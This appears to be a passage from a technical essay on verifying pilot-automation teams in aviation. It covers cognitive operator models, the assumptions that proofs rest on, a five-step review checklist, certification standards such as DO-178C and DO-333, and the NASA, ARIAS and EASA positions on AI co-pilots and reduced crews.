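The properties of interest are that a model completes its task and that it eventually stops. The paper includes no automated verification, so it proves neither. The jugs task would make a good first test, because the paper reports that the ACT-R version may loop.

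The translation omits learning, the random element in ACT-R's recall, and activation, which determines how easily ACT-R recalls a fact. Omitting activation matters most for the second model, which was built to explain the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a fact about something when they have learned more facts about it. ACT-R reproduces this delay by dividing activation among the competing facts. Without activation, the translated model can still give the right answer, but it does not reproduce the delay.

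The same effect could matter in a cockpit. If one chime has six possible meanings, a pilot may need longer to recall the right one. The group lists response times, random recall and learning as future work.

### Two steps from a person

A proof about a modelled operator applies to a real one if the model allows everything the real operator might do:

behaviours(person) ⊆ behaviours(model)

A model of an unrestricted operator, who can press any key at any time, covers every sequence of key presses a real person could make. A cognitive model allows fewer behaviours, so more properties hold, but someone must show that real people don't do what it leaves out. It includes plausible errors that a model of an ideal operator lacks, but not errors that its makers failed to foresee or that its cognitive architecture cannot produce.

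For a model learned from a simulation, the proof needs two such relations:

behaviours(person) ⊆ behaviours(simulation) ⊆ behaviours(learned model)

Random testing gives some evidence that the learned model matches the simulation. If 10,000 random sequences reveal no difference between the two, then by the rule from pilot trials a difference should occur in fewer than 3 in 10,000 sequences of the same kind. This bound may not hold on the road, where a sudden stop after a long quiet drive, for example, may be much more common than in the tests. Evidence that the simulation behaves like a real driver has to come from people. Hajnorouzi and colleagues modified a driver model that others had validated, but they did not compare the modified model with real drivers.

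Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues (2015), in *Abstraction of Analytical Models from Cognitive Models of Human Control*, derived their model of a person controlling a swarm of robots from a cognitive model rather than directly from data about people. They explain that such data are scarce and not always reliable, so a model built from them may fit only the people observed. A simulation can supply as much data as anyone wants, but any errors in the simulation carry over into all of the data. For example, if a simulated pilot cannot misread an alert, the data will contain no misreadings, however many times the simulation is run.

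Formal models of operators can be tested against data from people. Broccia (2019) modelled a person doing several tasks at once and compared the model with data from real users doing two tasks together. She then used it to analyse drivers using a navigation system, a medical operator setting several infusion pumps, and errors in air traffic control. The experiment makes the model more credible in these settings, but setting several pumps at work differs from doing two tasks in an experiment, so each new use needs some evidence of its own.

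A cognitive model needs much less supporting evidence if engineers use it only to look for possible design faults. Suppose a simulated pilot misses the GPS alert because it appears while they are reading the landing checklist. Engineers can recreate that moment in a flight simulator with real pilots. If the pilots miss the alert too, the engineers have found a design fault, even if the model predicted the wrong failure rate.

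## Judging whether the evidence is good enough to rely on

A certification specialist or an airline's safety manager may have to accept or reject somebody else's verification. This reviewer must decide whether the finished aircraft, with its real display and pilots, is safe enough. A proof about a model answers part of that question, so the reviewer has to check what connects the proof to the accident it is supposed to prevent.

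### From the hazard to the pilot

For the air taxi, one hazard is that the aircraft follows a wrong position into a building. The argument that this will not happen has six links:

| Link | Main evidence | Typical break | How the break shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | hazard analysis, accident and incident records | nobody listed the hazard | an incident or simulator session matches nothing in the analysis |
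| Team property | an argument that the property prevents the hazard | the property is too weak | somebody can describe an accident in which the property holds throughout |
| Component contracts | the proof, with tests for contradictions | the contracts conflict, or no pilot could keep one | the opposite of the property also passes, or pilots in a trial cannot do what the contract says |
| Program | model checking, tests, comparison with the contract | the model differs from the program | the simulator produces a run that the model rules out |
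| Display as built | inspection and fault tests in the finished cockpit | a message exists in the software but does not reach the pilot | engineers create the fault, and the pilot sees and hears nothing new |
| Operator as trained | trials with pilots, training records | pilots answer late, wrongly or not at all | response times exceed the limit, or crews respond in different ways |

A reviewer can test the second link without any tools by trying to describe an accident that could happen even though every property holds. This is easy for the air taxi, because two sensors can share an error and none of the nine properties involves the true position. The Royal Majesty's unconnected alarm switch broke the fifth link.

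The first link is the hardest to check, because a proof doesn't address hazards that nobody listed. Neogi and colleagues describe work at MIT that extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats a system as a set of controllers giving commands and receiving feedback. The extension searches for dangerous combinations of commands from several controllers, including gaps and overlaps in authority. In a gap, for example, the pilot and co-pilot might each leave a fault for the other to handle. The MIT team also classified 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that the more complicated interactions tended to be in systems not yet in service. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that this kind of analysis will become more necessary.

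CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from the US Naval Postgraduate School, goes too far in asserting that no current method links the desired properties of a whole system to verifiable software requirements, particularly for human-machine teams. AHMIIAS linked nine team properties to contracts, although it had no formal method for getting from the hazard to the property and relied on judgement for that step.

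### A review in five steps

A reviewer does not have to redo the proof. Five checks cover most of the breaks in the table.

1. *List every operator assumption and the evidence for it.* Assumptions can sit in the pilot's contract, in the steps of a task model, or in a design that works only if somebody reads a light. For the air taxi, the list would include that the pilot answers each alert within one step, chooses a landing site as soon as the options are ready, and commands an aborted landing only during the landing phase. The display can enforce the last of these. For the other two the evidence column is empty, and the reviewer now knows what to ask for.

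2. *Break each assumption and rerun the proof.* Let the modelled pilot stay silent, answer late, answer unprompted or give the wrong answer. If a safety property fails, the assumption needs strong evidence or the design has to change. If everything still passes, the proof may not need the assumption, though the reviewer should first rule out a vacuous proof. A busy pilot may break several assumptions at once, so it makes sense to try pairs as well. Six assumptions form 15 pairs, and 21 runs would cover every assumption and every pair.

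3. *Seed known errors to see whether the checks catch them.* AHMIIAS supplies a ready-made set in the nine errors it found. The most useful is the missing check that a sensor is reliable before the co-pilot recommends it, because nuXmv did not find it. If somebody puts the error back and all 50 queries still pass, the queries do not cover that rule. Suppose a reviewer seeds 20 errors and the checks catch 17. It would be wrong to conclude that the checks catch 85% of real errors, which may be subtler than the seeded ones. The three misses are more informative, since each points to a property that nobody wrote.

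4. *Confirm that the deployed program is the one the team translated.* Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about testing: test results support a claim about the software in service only if there is separate evidence that it is the software somebody tested. One simple check is to compute a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, for the rules that went into the translator and for the rules in the aircraft. If the two codes differ, so do the files. The check should also include the display software and the Java program that compares the sensors. It does not settle the matter for a learning co-pilot, whose rules may stay the same while its preferences change.

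5. *Repeat the checks after any change to the display, rules or procedures.* The five-second switch, for example, made some earlier results obsolete. A change outside the aircraft can have the same effect. Alves and colleagues ask what an autonomous system should do if it has the current procedure and the pilot is working from an older manual. The program would still match its proof, but the pilot would no longer respond as the proof assumes.

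A reviewer of the air taxi could not complete the first step using the published evidence. This is a reason to refuse to accept the claim that the crew is safe in service, but not the narrower claim that the sensor-switching contracts are consistent and imply the nine properties.

### What aviation rules accept

Developers of aircraft software usually satisfy the authorities by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It sets objectives for requirements, design, code and testing, with more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. There are 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic and 62 if it would be "major".

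Under ARP4761A, the industry guideline for safety assessment, analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. Neogi and colleagues explain that a separate human factors team does the analysis behind these descriptions. If the analysts expect pilots to cope, they may classify the hazard as less severe, and the software then has fewer objectives to meet. An optimistic assumption about pilots, like Boeing's about MCAS, can therefore also reduce scrutiny of the software.

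DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the method is sound (it never reports a property as true when it could be false), and justify every assumption. The nuXmv language would meet the first condition. The other two would take more work for the air taxi, because a wrong type declaration once made false properties pass, and the applicant would have to justify each line of the input template. The applicant must also test the finished program on the kind of computer that will run it and qualify any tool whose output replaces another check, which would presumably include the translator.

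Both documents concern software. A DO-333 proof could show that the co-pilot satisfies its contract, but neither document provides a way to verify that the pilot satisfies theirs.

The US flight-deck human-factors rule for large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1302, comes closer. It requires controls and displays to be clear and accessible, and equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and lets the crew intervene appropriately. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help skilled crews manage foreseeable errors. A manufacturer could compare the autopilot with a mental model as part of its evidence that the equipment is predictable, but not as evidence that the controls and displays are clear.

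Neogi and colleagues point out that this rule, like its counterparts for other aircraft, implicitly treats the aircraft as the tool of a pilot who is responsible for it. That description does not fit very well when a co-pilot changes sensors after five seconds of silence.

### What the ARIAS study found missing

Alves and colleagues, who worked at Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, wrote their report for NASA's ARIAS project ("Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems"). They considered airliners in which automation takes over work from one of the two pilots, and found four shortfalls in existing methods:

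- DO-178C prescribes activities and leaves the safety argument behind them implicit. This has worked for conventional software, but its measures of test coverage reveal little about a neural network, because tests can exercise all of the code without showing what the network has learned.
- Safety assessments largely assume that it is safe to disconnect the automation and give control back to the pilots.
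- Assessments treat updates to manuals, flight rules and maintenance only implicitly, although pilot and machine could end up working from different versions.
- Guidance on human-machine interaction covers commands, mode settings and displays, and offers little on a machine that shares in decisions. Alves and colleagues expect more mode confusion from such a machine.

The assumption about disconnecting is probably the most serious, because the more the automation does, the less prepared the pilot will be to take over. On Air France 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, which fell into the ocean.

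Alves and colleagues want future systems to "never give up". In a similar emergency, the automation could offer to hold the aircraft steady while the pilot looks for the cause. But nobody can guarantee that this is safe without airspeed data, so they suggest adjusting certification requirements for such situations. They warn that manufacturers could use the exception to escape difficult requirements, and that the system could enter its emergency mode when there is no emergency.

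Their main recommendation is the *assurance case*, a structured argument that states each claim, the evidence for it, and why that evidence is sufficient. The six links above are a small example. Reviewers should search for objections until they cannot imagine new information that would overturn the argument. Where the surroundings are too unpredictable for this, the case may include an entry for dangers nobody has identified. Alves and colleagues admit that this leaves an "ugly and visible incompleteness", but they prefer it to hiding the gap.

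They also rely heavily on monitors that watch the system in flight, and cite a useful result about them. Let p be the probability that the main system fails when the aircraft needs it, and q the probability that a simple monitor contains any fault at all. Then

P(the main system fails and the monitor misses it) ≤ p × q

The reason is that a faultless monitor never misses a failure, so the pair can fail only if the monitor has a fault. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. A proof that the monitor is correct reduces q, which gives formal verification a very direct value here. (The estimates of p and q may themselves depend on each other, so Alves and colleagues advise making them conservative.)

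A pilot cannot take the monitor's place in this formula. Every pilot misses something occasionally, so q would be 1 and the bound would be no better than p.

Alves and colleagues propose further research on a top-down approach to safety assurance, monitoring, methods for assuring human-machine interaction, automated reasoning to support safety analysis, and the ethics of autonomous systems.

### What NASA still wants to know

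NASA researchers returned to the subject seven years later. In their memorandum of April 2025, Graydon and colleagues call for research on five things:

- how well human-machine teams perform as a whole
- what happens when people and machines divide the work in new ways
- how well people in such teams can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw
- how to show that AI components do what they should and nothing harmful
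- what makes communication between people and machines clear, timely and accurate

In their companion paper from May 2025, Neogi and colleagues explain why unforeseen dangers are such a problem. Researchers have studied how people fail much more than how they succeed, so designers have little data on what pilots do to rescue a flight. A designer who gives some of the pilot's work to a machine therefore cannot fully predict whether the pilot will still be able to rescue one. Neogi and colleagues conclude that no design assurance process will ever identify all the hazards of a complex system in an open environment.

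They also say that a pilot can be counted on to handle a failure only if the pilot has enough time to respond, enough awareness of the situation, and skills that have not faded. A reviewer could add all three to the list of operator assumptions. On some designs, even an excellent pilot may not be able to help. For example, if the rotor control system of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear what anyone aboard could do.

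They think standards for the new teams must wait for this research because nobody yet knows what the standards should contain. Meanwhile, they suggest introducing the aircraft in stages, through operations such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk also stand to benefit. Engineers would collect data during these operations to detect problems before they cause accidents. The proposal is sensible, but pilots flying through smoke or storm damage may behave differently from those carrying commuters.

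### Where the regulators stand

In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with its first proposed AI rules. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that they set general standards of assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Until then, manufacturers of an AI co-pilot have only draft European AI rules to work from.

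In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its guidance that covers two more techniques, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. The air taxi's learning co-pilot uses both, since its Soar rules are symbolic and rewards adjust its preferences. The draft also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

EASA has reached a firmer conclusion on manufacturers' proposal to let one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. After a research project, it concluded in 2025 that safety equivalent to today's two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It will concentrate on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and any later step will depend on experience with that technology. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the decision was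 originally due in 2027.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives a good example of testing an assumption about operators. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the procedure required the resting pilot to recover before rejoining the flight. In the simulator, most participants had difficulty following this rule when something failed. Several called a fixed recovery time artificial, and it seemed especially unrealistic when the captain was the one who had been asleep. A proof that assumed the pilot would wait could have been valid without describing how crews actually behave.

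Rutten and colleagues also compared sensors with a human colleague, who in one simulation study took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. They identified no equipment accurate enough to match this. Overall, they found a lack of evidence rather than evidence of danger. For instance, manufacturers had not disclosed details of the systems that would support the crew's briefings, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further and says that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but it can cite EASA's own project in support.

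The US position is less specific. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June to speed up the integration of automated flight-deck technology and to align their approval processes. The announced commitments do not specify what evidence an applicant needs. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and a co-pilot that keeps adapting to its pilot belongs to the second group. US airline rules still require at least two pilots.

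The air taxi is designed for only one pilot, so its makers would have to show that one pilot with this co-pilot is safe enough, but not that the co-pilot replaces a person.

### Do early proofs repay their cost?

Proving properties early is useful because changes are easier to make before the system is built. Neogi and colleagues report that the AHMIIAS model let the team see how a decision would complicate the later safety assessment while the design was still open. A two-step counterexample exposed the effect of a silent pilot without the need for a real one. Proofs can also save effort in trials by showing which responses matter most. Doing the proofs before the trials matters because if 300 pilots each spend an hour in a simulator and someone then finds a flaw that changes the alert, much of that work has to be repeated.

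On the other hand, money and specialists are limited, and the assumptions about the operator are often the weakest part of the case. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the program and a 20% chance that the operator assumptions are wrong. A perfect proof of the program would remove at most one percentage point of doubt, while a trial that halved the doubt about operators would remove ten. Boeing's mistake about MCAS, for example, was in its assumptions about pilots. The AHMIIAS work also partly supports the critics, because its researchers went on to 50 queries and a learning co-pilot without publishing a trial with human pilots.

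The objection is much stronger against the later proofs than against the first. A model made of contracts is small, and writing it forces the team to list its assumptions about operators. Before anyone translates the program, the team should probably run a rough trial with a dozen pilots, because a verified program is of little use if pilots ignore its alerts. Twelve correct responses would prove very little, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. But if three of the twelve missed the alert, the team would learn that its assumption is false while the design is still easy to change.
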